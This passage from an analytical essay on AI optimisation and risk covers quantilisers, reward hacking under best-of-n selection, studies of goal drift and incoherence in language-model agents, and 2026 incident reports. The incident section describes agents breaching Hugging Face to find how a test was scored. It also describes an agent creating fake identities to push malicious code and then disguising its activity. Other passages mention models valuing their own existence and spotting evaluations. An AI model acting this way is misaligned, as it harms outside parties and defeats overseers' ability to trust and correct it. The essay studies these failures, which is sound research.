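Choosing the answer with the highest predicted reward works better with 100 candidates than with 10, but with 10,000 the results are disastrous, and the predicted reward does not reveal the failure. The program only compares a finite list of answers rather than searching for the best possible one, but a long enough list will usually contain an answer whose predicted reward is far too high.

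*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Hadi Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) studies how true reward rises and then falls as selection increases under best-of-n and related methods. It proposes a way to tune the amount of selection so that true reward ends up near its peak. This tuning requires some information about true reward, which people lack when the harm is new or rare.

Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from how well the proxy tracks the true reward under a trusted policy. Let $r$ be the correlation between the two, and measure all gains in standard deviations. If the system's behaviour differs from the trusted policy's by an amount $\chi^2$ (a standard measure of the distance between two distributions), then

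$$\text{true gain} \ \geq\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and the proxy scores follow a bell curve. If a system picks at random from the top 10% of trusted behaviour, the proxy gain is about 1.76 and $\chi^2$ is 9, so the true gain is at least 0.5. If it picks from the top 1%, the proxy gain rises to 2.67, but $\chi^2$ rises to 99, and the formula guarantees only that the true reward will fall by no more than about 1.9. The true gain could still be 2.4, if the true rewards also follow a bell curve and the two are related in the simplest way. But we can't tell which case we are in from a correlation measured on ordinary behaviour, because it reveals little about rare behaviour. A proxy that looks excellent in testing can therefore become untrustworthy at a modest level of optimisation.

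### Quantilisers: optimising by a fixed amount

If moderate optimisation helps and extreme optimisation harms, designers could try to build a system that optimises only by a set amount. Jessica Taylor (2016) proposed this in *Quantilizers*. A quantiliser takes a fraction $q$ and a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a competent person might take. It ranks the actions by the objective and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$ of the distribution.

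With $q = 0.01$, the cancer system would consider the kinds of research plan that human scientists propose, and choose at random from the best-scoring 1%. Unlike a satisficer's threshold, the random choice provides a guarantee. The top 1% contains a hundredth of the original probability, so restricting the choice to that part makes each remaining plan 100 times as likely as before, and gives every other plan a probability of zero. No plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely, and therefore

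$$\text{expected harm} \ \leq\ \frac{1}{q} \times \text{expected harm under the trusted distribution}$$

Suppose a plan drawn from the trusted distribution has a 0.0001 probability of causing a disaster. With $q = 0.01$, the quantiliser's probability of causing one is at most $0.0001/0.01 = 0.01$, or 1%. It reaches 1% only if every disastrous plan is among the top-scoring 1%. If disasters are as common among high-scoring plans as elsewhere, the probability stays at 0.0001. A maximiser has no such bound, because it always chooses the top-scoring plan, which may be disastrous.

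The guarantee is attractive because it doesn't require knowing which plans are harmful or why the objective is wrong. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar property, since it makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely as it would be in a single sample. This is why choosing from 100 answers in the earlier table led to disaster only 1% of the time.

But the protection weakens as $q$ gets smaller. At $q = 0.001$ the limit is 10%, and at $q = 0.0001$ it is 100%, which gives no protection. It also weakens with repetition. If a quantiliser makes 100 independent choices, each with a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. A designer could instead apply the rule once to a whole sequence of actions, but would then need a trusted distribution over sequences.

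It is also hard to know whether the trusted distribution is as safe as it looks. If the real probability of disaster is 0.001, the limit at $q = 0.01$ is 10%, and a team would have to observe thousands of plans to tell that probability from a lower one. Human plans may be safe partly because people carry them out slowly, with colleagues watching. The same estimate no longer applies to a machine that carries out those plans a million times faster.

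It is also unclear whether anyone would want to use a quantiliser. If one human plan in a million would cure cancer, a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ picks that plan at most one time in 10,000. Lowering $q$ makes that plan more likely but weakens the guarantee to the same extent. Buyers who want results that people have never achieved will want a small $q$, or no quantiliser at all. Turner and Tadepalli showed that quantilisers are retargetable, but that doesn't remove Taylor's limit. If trusted plans almost never involve taking power from people, a quantiliser with a moderate $q$ will rarely choose plans that do.

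### A dangerous answer from a system that wants nothing

All these models describe a system that pushes towards its objective. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues that strongly optimised output can be dangerous even if the system that produced it has no aims. Its thought experiment involves a text-prediction model with excellent intuition but no memory, no wishes and no plans that last beyond a single step of computation. The model's builder has read the arguments about AI risk and checked that none of them seems to apply.

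A builder asks a language model for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests ordering them online. When the builder asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and runs whatever code comes back. The model writes this program without having formed a secret plan, because it has learned to give good answers, it has learned that programs can call language models, and a program that tries many ideas is a good answer to the question.

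In the story, the builder doesn't run the program, but the essay considers what might have happened if they had. The program could have crashed, or placed a dozen annoying orders. But one of the many calls to the model might have produced a suggestion to fix the poor coordination between attempts by keeping track of the time. Another might have rewritten the main program to allow this, and later calls might have added a shared database and shut down the branches that were wasting effort. The result would be an organised system that pursues paperclips, even though the model it is built from doesn't have that goal.

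The essay's story is a good objection to the idea that a system is safe because it isn't an agent. People can turn a model into part of an agent with a few lines of code that call it in a loop, and the model itself may suggest those lines. But the essay's title overstates the role of optimality. The essay calls the program roughly the minimum that could work, and the model makes up the name of the command it needs to call itself. The story requires a model good enough to propose the loop and repair it, not one that gives the best possible answer.

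The scenario also requires many things to go right. The essay argues that most branches can fail as long as one survives, which would be likely with enough independent branches. But the branches all come from the same model, so they will tend to make the same mistakes, and running more of them doesn't help if one flaw stops them all. Somebody also has to run the program and give it access to computers and money.

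The essay accepts that the thought experiment still involves an agent. By the time the assembled system could threaten anyone, it would have a goal, carry out plans and work around obstacles, much as Soares's definition of wanting requires. Testing the language model alone for hidden motives would find nothing, because the motive comes from the user's question and the loop around the model. Developers would have to test the whole system, with its tools and permissions, on the tasks people will actually give it.

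## Experiments: how consistently do language-model agents pursue goals?

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same task thirty times to see whether they went wrong in the same way each time. A model might consistently pursue a goal that its developers didn't intend, as Russell's cancer system does. Or it might be a "hot mess", whose mistakes don't serve any goal.

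### Splitting an error in two

Suppose the right answer to a question is 0. One agent always answers 3, and another answers 3 or −3 at random. Every answer is off by 3, so both agents have an average squared error of 9. But the first agent is wrong in the same way every time, while the second is right on average and all its error comes from variation. In general,

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

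The bias is the distance between the agent's average answer and the right one. The variance is the average squared distance between the agent's answers and its own average. Hägele and colleagues define *incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance:

$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

The agent that always answers 3 has an incoherence of 0/9, or 0, and the agent that answers at random has an incoherence of 9/9, or 1. An agent that answers 4 half the time and 0 the other half has an average answer of 2, so its squared bias and variance are both 4, and its incoherence is 4/8, or 0.5.

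Multiple-choice answers aren't numbers, so the researchers treat each answer as a list of probabilities, one for each option, and split the error in a similar way. In the version that uses squared differences, a model that guesses at random among four options has an incoherence of only 0.5, because its average answer (25% for every option) is still wrong. A value of 1 means that a model is right on average but unreliable on any one attempt.

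### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

The study covers three models that were among the most advanced in summer 2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. It also covers Qwen3, a family of open models in several sizes, up to 32 billion parameters. All of these models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each question or task, from several sources:

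- GPQA and MMLU, two sets of multiple-choice questions on advanced science and general knowledge
- SWE-bench, here a set of 500 software problems, in which the error depends on how many automatic tests the model's code fails
- questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objectives

On all of them, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This might only mean that hard questions take longer and produce more varied mistakes, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the *same* question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. The same was true of software tasks when the researchers split attempts by number of actions.

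Another possible explanation is that the question itself makes errors more varied in longer attempts. A hasty mistake might lead to only one wrong option, while long, plausible arguments could lead to any of them. We would then learn little about the model from this comparison.

Hägele and colleagues suggest that length matters because small deviations build up over a long sequence unless something corrects them, though they didn't test this explanation. A small chance of failure at each setback adds up over a long project in much the same way.

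Averaging several attempts can correct for this. When the researchers tried it with o4-mini on GPQA, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers they averaged. Averaging nine answers from the agent that says 3 or −3 would cut its variance from 9 to 1, but the agent that always says 3 would still have an error of 9. Agents that act in the world can rarely use averaging, since they often can't undo an action and try again.

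Using a developer-provided setting to ask a model to reason for longer also made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4. This effect was much smaller than the difference in consistency between attempts in which a model happened to reason for longer and those in which it didn't.

### Are larger models more consistent?

The results on model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model took to reason about them, a rough measure of difficulty. On the easiest questions, errors were more consistent in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones. On the hardest, they were less consistent in larger models, though the researchers call this trend noisy. They found a similar pattern in Google's Gemma 3 models, but in Meta's Llama 3 models, errors on the hardest questions didn't become less consistent with size.

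A model can become more incoherent even as its bias and variance both fall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.40 and a variance of 0.40, and a large model has 0.05 and 0.15. Incoherence rises from 50% to 75%, but squared bias, the consistent part of the error, falls to an eighth of its earlier value.

The researchers also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias shrank much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that these networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably. This part of the study is closest to the debate about optimisers, because the networks were imitating one. But they always took the step they rated most likely, so the variance came from their different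 starting points, not from giving different answers to the same question.

Hägele and colleagues also include an earlier survey, in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single set of goals explained their behaviour. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The opinions of eleven people are weak evidence about machines, and an animal may seem single-minded just because there isn't much it can do.

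### From errors to accidents

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal the system was not trained to have. In their blog post about the study, they give the example of a system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They conclude that research should focus relatively more on badly chosen training goals and less on how to constrain a perfect optimiser.

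Hägele and colleagues' reasoning leaves out an important class of cases, those in which the training objective differs from what people wanted. They believe the two matched closely in their own tasks, and they expect the opposite result where they don't match. As models become more capable, variance and failures to learn the training objective should both shrink towards zero, and most of the remaining error would come from the gap between that objective and what people wanted. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's budget model, for example, the machine pursues research because its designers left patient care out of the objective. So even if Hägele and colleagues are right, a very capable model could consistently pursue a bad proxy.

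Inconsistency is also less reassuring if a system runs often. If one run in 1,000 takes a dangerous course and a company starts a million runs, about 1,000 of them will be dangerous.

### Does inconsistency on a benchmark tell us about goals?

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post, objects that the paper measures incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, which doesn't show how much error there is. By this definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly incoherent although it is hardly ever wrong, and a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent. The post also argues that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments, so the paper's abstract emphasises the exceptions.

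Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, replied that it depends on how much weight we give to each experiment. He added that a model with high variance and tiny bias would be much better to have, because any goal it pursued without being trained to would probably differ between copies and change over time. He expects that if a model deceived people to reach its own goal, this would show up as bias, since the model would keep bringing about the same unwanted outcome.

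That holds only if the fixed goal produces the same error every time. An agent that wants to sabotage software might always break one test in ten, choosing the test at random. The researchers' formula for SWE-bench would give it an error of 0.1, a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, so its incoherence would be 90% even though its aim never changes. And an agent that behaves perfectly during evaluation while waiting for a better opportunity makes no errors to classify.

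The measure also compares separate runs, whereas an agent pursuing a goal does harm within a run. Suppose an agent adopts a random goal at the start of each run and pursues it relentlessly until the end. Its failures would look very incoherent, but any one of its runs could be dangerous. One of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. In the same reply, the researcher acknowledged that the study doesn't measure how consistent a model's errors are within a single run. The team then revised its blog post, where it now describes the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent and the effect of longer tasks as the most robust finding.

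A reader of the critical post added that a system can become less unified and more powerful at the same time. Google, for example, is probably less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it is no easier to compete with now.

I think the critics are right that the study provides little evidence about whether models have goals. It does give us reason to doubt that a model which fails at a long task will fail in the same way next time. Anyone who expects several copies of a model to cooperate on an unintended plan needs some evidence that the copies would settle on the same one.

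### Preferences that get more orderly

Researchers find more consistency when they ask models for preferences than when they give them long tasks. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders to estimate how often a model chose each outcome.

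They then looked for a utility function that would fit the answers. In their model, each outcome $x$ has an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$. To predict the choice between $x$ and $y$, they measure the gap between the two in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}$$

The probability of choosing $x$ is then the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $d$. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose the better one about 84% of the time. The better the fit, the more the answers resemble choices based on a single, slightly noisy ranking of outcomes.

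As models got larger, the fit improved, and the models chose more decisively and had fewer cyclic preferences. For the largest models, the chance that preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%, compared with 25% for a model that picked at random. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models develop value systems. They also report some disturbing values, including cases in which a model valued its own existence above human well-being.

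This result seems to match the prediction of coherence arguments that capable systems drift towards consistent preferences, but the cause must be different. Those arguments say that agents become consistent because they would otherwise lose things they value, and nobody in this experiment exploited the models or gave them a reason to repair their preferences. The consistency may instead come from the human writing the models learned from, or from a better understanding of the questions.

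The design also can't detect the preferential gaps that Thornley describes. A model with no preference between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album still has to answer "A" or "B". If it chooses each item about half the time, it looks indifferent. Researchers could distinguish a gap from indifference by adding a dollar to the egg and seeing whether the answers change. A model that always answers "A" also looks indifferent, because the researchers swap the order of the options. Part of the increase in decisiveness may therefore come from larger models' answers depending more on the content of the options.

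A model may also choose a letter without ever acting on the preference it expresses. For example, it may prefer owning a parrot to not owning one but never do anything to get one. Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o about the cancer example has the same weakness, though GPT-4o's answer was reassuring. To connect a measured preference to risk, we would have to see the model give something up to satisfy it over a long task.

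We also can't assume that a model has a settled view on the questions that matter most for safety. In an example from Hägele and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 repeatedly answers a question about being disconnected and switches between the two options on almost every attempt. They chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the set, so it isn't typical. But a system with a firm reason to avoid shutdown, like Omohundro's chess robot, shouldn't answer that way unless it is hiding its view.

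### Goals that drift under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built a stock-trading simulation to test whether an agent keeps its original goal through a long job, which neither experiment above does. The agent manages money for a fictional firm. Its *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of its text, sets its goal as either maximising profit or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. News articles and emails then push it towards the other goal without instructing it to switch.

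They scored drift by comparing the agent with a version of itself that gets no such messages. If the undisturbed agent puts 80% of its budget into suitable stocks and the pressured agent puts in 60%, the drift is 0.2. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random variations of each simulation.

All four models drifted from their assigned goals. When the system prompt simply told them to minimise emissions, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37 after 30 simulated quarters. When it told them to maximise profit, Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6, and the two more capable models scored above 0.9. Whether the agents had a fixed objective depended largely on a couple of sentences of instruction. Drift almost disappeared when the researchers added a reminder that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore the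 other goal.

Messages caused the most drift when they appealed to values that developers train into models, such as being helpful or avoiding harm. For example, an email might say that pensioners were depending on higher returns. The agents may therefore have drifted because they were weighing their instructions against other things they already cared about, as Thorstad and Amodei would expect, rather than because they were forgetful. If so, they are poor examples of single-minded optimisation, but their underlying values may not have changed.

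*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It used an even more explicit prompt and ten variations of each simulation. Over 30 quarters of pressure to abandon the profit goal, the newer models showed at most minor fluctuations, while GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

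The newer models did much worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 quarters, then gave its entire record to another model, which continued for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini with extended reasoning usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only the two GPT-5 models consistently returned to the goal in the system prompt.

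This matters because companies increasingly have agents take over each other's work. An agent that keeps its goal under direct pressure can still pick up a different one from the previous agent's records. But an agent with a dangerous goal could also hand over to one that follows its own instructions, which would stop the drift.

An agent with low drift can still be unsafe. Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency department in which the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and deaths among critically ill patients pushed it to treat the sickest first. An agent that did what most people would want therefore got a high drift score. Most of the newer models kept to the insurance rule, and they recovered from inherited drift more easily than in the trading simulation. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a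 portfolio, but they ran only five variations of each simulation. They also point out that agents that hold their goals more firmly may be harder to correct.

### Letting go of a means

Both trading studies also tested whether an agent can stop pursuing a means once it has served its purpose. Arike and colleagues told agents to minimise emissions in the long run, but first to make a profit until the fund reached a certain size. They were looking for early signs of *intrinsification*, in which an agent comes to treat something useful, such as money or power, as an end in itself.

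Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back to buying low-emission stocks in all 240 runs, even after 64 quarters of making money. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Agents were more likely to fail by keeping the profitable stocks they already owned than by buying new ones. Similarly, in one of Menon and colleagues' experiments, most models that inherited a long record from GPT-4o mini bought the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held, although their instructions required it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently sold them within ten quarters.

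Arike and colleagues found signs that agents go on holding wealth they no longer need because they tend to copy the pattern of their earlier replies. When the researchers filled the early part of the record with a single long, meaningless message, most agents drifted much less. When they replaced only the agent's own earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies, though most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. An agent that copies its earlier replies may look like the agents in Bostrom's thesis when it holds on to wealth, but it doesn't have to reason that money is useful, and it would go on giving money away if that was what it had been doing.

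In the *goal reversal* test, Menon and colleagues ran an agent with the profit goal for 15 quarters, then edited the system prompt to give it the emissions goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently went on pursuing profit, while Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually adopted the new goal. An agent that kept pursuing profit in order to protect its goal would be showing what Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. But the agents may have missed the change, since nothing in the record pointed it out, and the researchers say they can't tell which explanation is right. Either way, the agent at first keeps doing what the people who edited the prompt no longer want. But an agent that missed the change will probably comply when somebody points it out, while one that is protecting its goal may not.

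It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Developers use it to train models to reason at length, so the comparisons between standard and reasoning versions provide weak evidence. In these simulations, reasoning often helped models return to the goal they had been given, although it didn't help Sonnet 4.5 stop pursuing an instrumental goal after it was given GPT-4o mini's record. But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the training. For example, users can switch Sonnet 4.5's extended reasoning on or off, so both versions are the same model with the same training.

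The instructions also specified the instrumental goal and when to drop it, whereas the agent in Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments works out for itself that resources or survival would help. A better test would compare two copies of a model, only one of them trained with reinforcement learning, on a task in which avoiding shutdown would be useful but is never mentioned.

### Consistent, erratic and unstable at once

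These findings need not conflict, because each study measures something different. Mazeika and colleagues ask a model for one letter at a time and average its answers over many attempts. Hägele and colleagues examine mistakes on tasks that can take many steps. The goal-drift studies test how well an agent follows one instruction as its context fills with other material.

One agent could show all three patterns: consistent preferences, variable execution, and an effective goal that changes over time. Suppose a trading agent prefers lower emissions to higher profits in 98 of 100 direct questions. When it manages a fund, it makes small errors that add up, so thirty runs with the same instructions produce thirty different portfolios. When it inherits the records of a profit-seeking predecessor, it keeps the oil stocks it finds there.

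People are often like this too. Someone can sincerely prefer being healthy but exercise erratically and gradually take up the habits of a new workplace. We would predict this person's behaviour badly if we assumed they maximised their health, but we would also be wrong to say they had no preferences.

For the risk arguments, it matters which of these changes as models improve. If models' preferences are already orderly and only their execution is unreliable, more reliable models would be better at bringing about whatever they prefer, and the values that Mazeika and colleagues report would become more worrying. If the measured preferences are mostly a way of answering questions, more reliable models would mainly be better at following instructions. To tell which is true, researchers would have to give the same models both kinds of test and check whether a model's answers about outcomes predict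 what it does in a simulation.

### From these agents to a more capable planner

The models in these studies all date from 2025 or earlier, and several are much older than the agents companies now use. The results most clearly contradict the assumption that an agent finds the best plan. These models didn't, and they often failed to carry out a plan they had correctly identified. Few people on either side of the debate would have expected otherwise. Carlsmith's argument needs only an agent that plans well enough to notice when power would help, and none of these tests measured that ability.

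The drift studies show that a goal set in a prompt can stay fixed through a long simulation or disappear within a few quarters, depending on the model, the wording and the record. Arike and colleagues note that they didn't study goals that a model acquires in training, which would matter more in most risk arguments. A model with such goals could abandon one instruction after another while those goals stayed the same.

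The trading simulation hardly tests whether agents pursue a goal without limit. It gives the agent a budget and trading tools, but no way to take over the firm or stop anyone from closing the fund, so a satisficer and an agent with unlimited ambitions could make the same trades.

Sohl-Dickstein expects experimental trends to be a better guide than thought experiments to how superintelligent systems will fail. He points out that trends in how error falls with model size have often held from tiny models to very large ones. This is a fair reason to run experiments, but such a trend predicts only the quantity that researchers measured. If incoherence on multiple-choice questions keeps rising, we can forecast more of it on harder multiple-choice questions. We can't infer how a system would behave if it could earn money, copy itself or outwit the people in charge of it, because no model in the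 data could do those things.

Trends can also change when developers work on a problem. Under the same pressure and with the same instructions, GPT-4o mini drifted but the newer models hardly did, so extrapolating from GPT-4o mini would have given the wrong answer within about a year. Developers want agents to finish long tasks, which gives them a strong incentive to reduce the variability that Hägele and colleagues measured. They may not reduce bias as quickly, particularly if it comes from a training objective they mistakenly think is right.

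A more capable model is also more likely to recognise a test. In a few transcripts, Menon and colleagues saw models remark that somebody might be evaluating them. A model that can't plan far ahead gains little from noticing a test. A much better planner with a goal of its own would have a reason to answer consistently and correctly until the evaluation was over, and its results would look the same as those of a model that does what people ask.

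## Incidents: what imperfect agents have done outside the laboratory

The agents in the trading simulations could damage only an imaginary fund, but in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month, agents being tested at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tried to deceive real software developers. OpenAI also reported that one of its internal models had got round restrictions during long tasks. None of these agents was a perfect optimiser. They misjudged their situation, followed plans that led nowhere and, in the Hugging Face case, sometimes crashed their own machines.

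An incident like this might come from a proxy objective that the agent pursued competently, from inconsistent behaviour, or from a faulty set-up, such as an impossible task or contradictory instructions. If the agent was pursuing a proxy, its methods might vary across repeated runs, but they should keep serving the same end. If it was inconsistent, the runs should go wrong in unrelated ways. If the set-up was to blame, fixing it should stop the behaviour. An incident can have more than one of these causes.

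### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must use a known weakness in a program to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' behaviour for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents found a place where they could leave messages for each other, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

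In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, gained access to credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored, whereas Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking for answers that would let them pass it. An estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's tasks are accidentally impossible to solve in the intended way, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had one of these tasks. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the benchmark's paper, and they believed that a scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. They attacked Hugging Face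 hoping to find clues about this scorer.

OpenAI wasn't running any such check, so an agent could have got a perfect score by submitting the flag it already had. The attack was therefore pointless even by the agents' own standards. The agents' mistake made the harm worse in this case, because a perfectly informed optimiser of the score would have cheated on the test and left Hugging Face alone.

A false belief doesn't prove that an agent is bad at optimising. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 95% chance that the check exists. By its estimate, submitting the flag has a 5% chance of passing. If it thinks further searching has a 10% chance of leading to a pass, a maximiser will keep searching. Other mistakes are better evidence of poor optimising. Some agents used very little data to predict when their machines would reset, and were wrong. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a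 risky plan and went ahead when nobody did. Many joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help them. By 13 July, when the period under investigation ended, the agents still hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer.

### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues had AI systems label the motives that 100 agents expressed in their written reasoning as they joined the attack. An agent could have several:

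| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or shared infrastructure in general | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, read most of the records for them, and they warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Still, the count was 97 out of 100, so many labels could be wrong without changing the overall finding.

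The 66 agents with a general interest in credentials and infrastructure come closest to the pursuit of all-purpose resources that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

More surprisingly, several agents ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the others. One had a very large budget left but believed it would fail anyway because it had already seen its flag. It reasoned that its own "utility" might already be close to zero and agreed to the experiment. This fits Bostrom's account of survival as a means to an end, since staying in operation was no longer much use to that agent. But a goal of passing its own test can't explain why it cared whether other agents passed theirs. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations.

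Another agent devised a mechanism for telling the group how its own submission was scored. Shortly before submitting, it estimated that a more ambitious version had perhaps a 20% chance of ruining its task and would help in fewer than 5% of cases, so it removed the mechanism. These agents compared drawbacks and benefits, much as Pollock's planner does, but they gave different weights to their own success and the group's, so no single utility function obviously fits them all.

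### Which reading fits

Inconsistency explains many of the agents' failures, but independent blunders wouldn't lead hundreds of agents to attack the same company. Of the 533 agents that were already using the message board before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. However, they didn't decide independently, because they were all reading the same messages. One agent justified carrying on with the words "task impossible, peers doing it." Imitation could have produced much of the agreement, even if few of the agents would have chosen this target on their own.

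The set-up clearly contributed to the incident. OpenAI had given the agents impossible tasks, a shared service through which they could communicate, and fewer safeguards than it uses in its products. It also had earlier warnings. In May, agents given training tasks that were accidentally impossible had tried to reach outside systems and left notes asking other agents for help. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company missed some of the signs and failed to act on others.

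But the instructions clearly limited agents to the specified weakness, and the agents often acknowledged that Hugging Face was out of bounds. At least one refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Others limited their actions, and one vetoed a plan to email a real researcher, but ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. The impossible tasks help explain why agents started looking for another way to pass, but not why they continued after recognising that they had gone beyond the task.

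The evidence therefore suggests that the agents pursued a proxy objective with great technical skill and poor judgement, in a set-up that encouraged them to do so. OpenAI wanted to learn whether an agent could exploit a particular weakness, whereas the agents were trying to pass the evaluations. So OpenAI can describe their actions as a by-product of trying to solve the evaluations and also, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks.

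We still don't know how the agents came to behave this way. According to its technical report, OpenAI trained the internal model while agents could use an earlier message board and reach the internet without permission, so training may have rewarded them for looking for loopholes. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI excluded this question, and The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to investigate such causes. Knowing the cause would help predict when agents will behave this way again. An agent that looks for loopholes only to get a high score should stop when nothing is being scored, but one with a habit of getting round obstacles may do so on any task.

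### Ten runs out of 122

Unlike most accounts of incidents, AISI's *Incident Report* includes the number of runs without one. AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake identities, used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code and, when challenged, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

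Ten of the 122 runs is about 8%, but the share differs greatly between models. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, so the other nine runs must have involved Anthropic's Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

If every Mythos 5 run had an independent 21% chance of going wrong like this, someone who tested the model ten times would still have about a 10% chance of never seeing it happen. The runs weren't fully independent, though, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The count of 19 actions is an even worse guide to frequency, since most of them were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

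So the behaviour varied from run to run but could be very persistent within a run. If we score each Mythos 5 run as 1 when it included unsanctioned action and 0 otherwise, the average is 0.21, the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.17. By Hägele and colleagues' measure, about 79% of the error is incoherent. That is no reassurance about a single persistent run, such as the one in which the agent kept inventing new identities.

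AISI also made mistakes in setting up the exercise. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it had to go beyond the intended task to succeed. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and hadn't specifically told them to leave real people alone or not to misuse that access. But in some runs an agent behaved this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended, so a corrected prompt wouldn't have prevented everything.

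AISI says it is not yet certain when the agent in the most serious case understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. The agent may have mistaken the maintainer it deceived for a character in the exercise. It would be much more worrying if the agent knew he was real, because that would mean it was willing to harm a person to finish a task.

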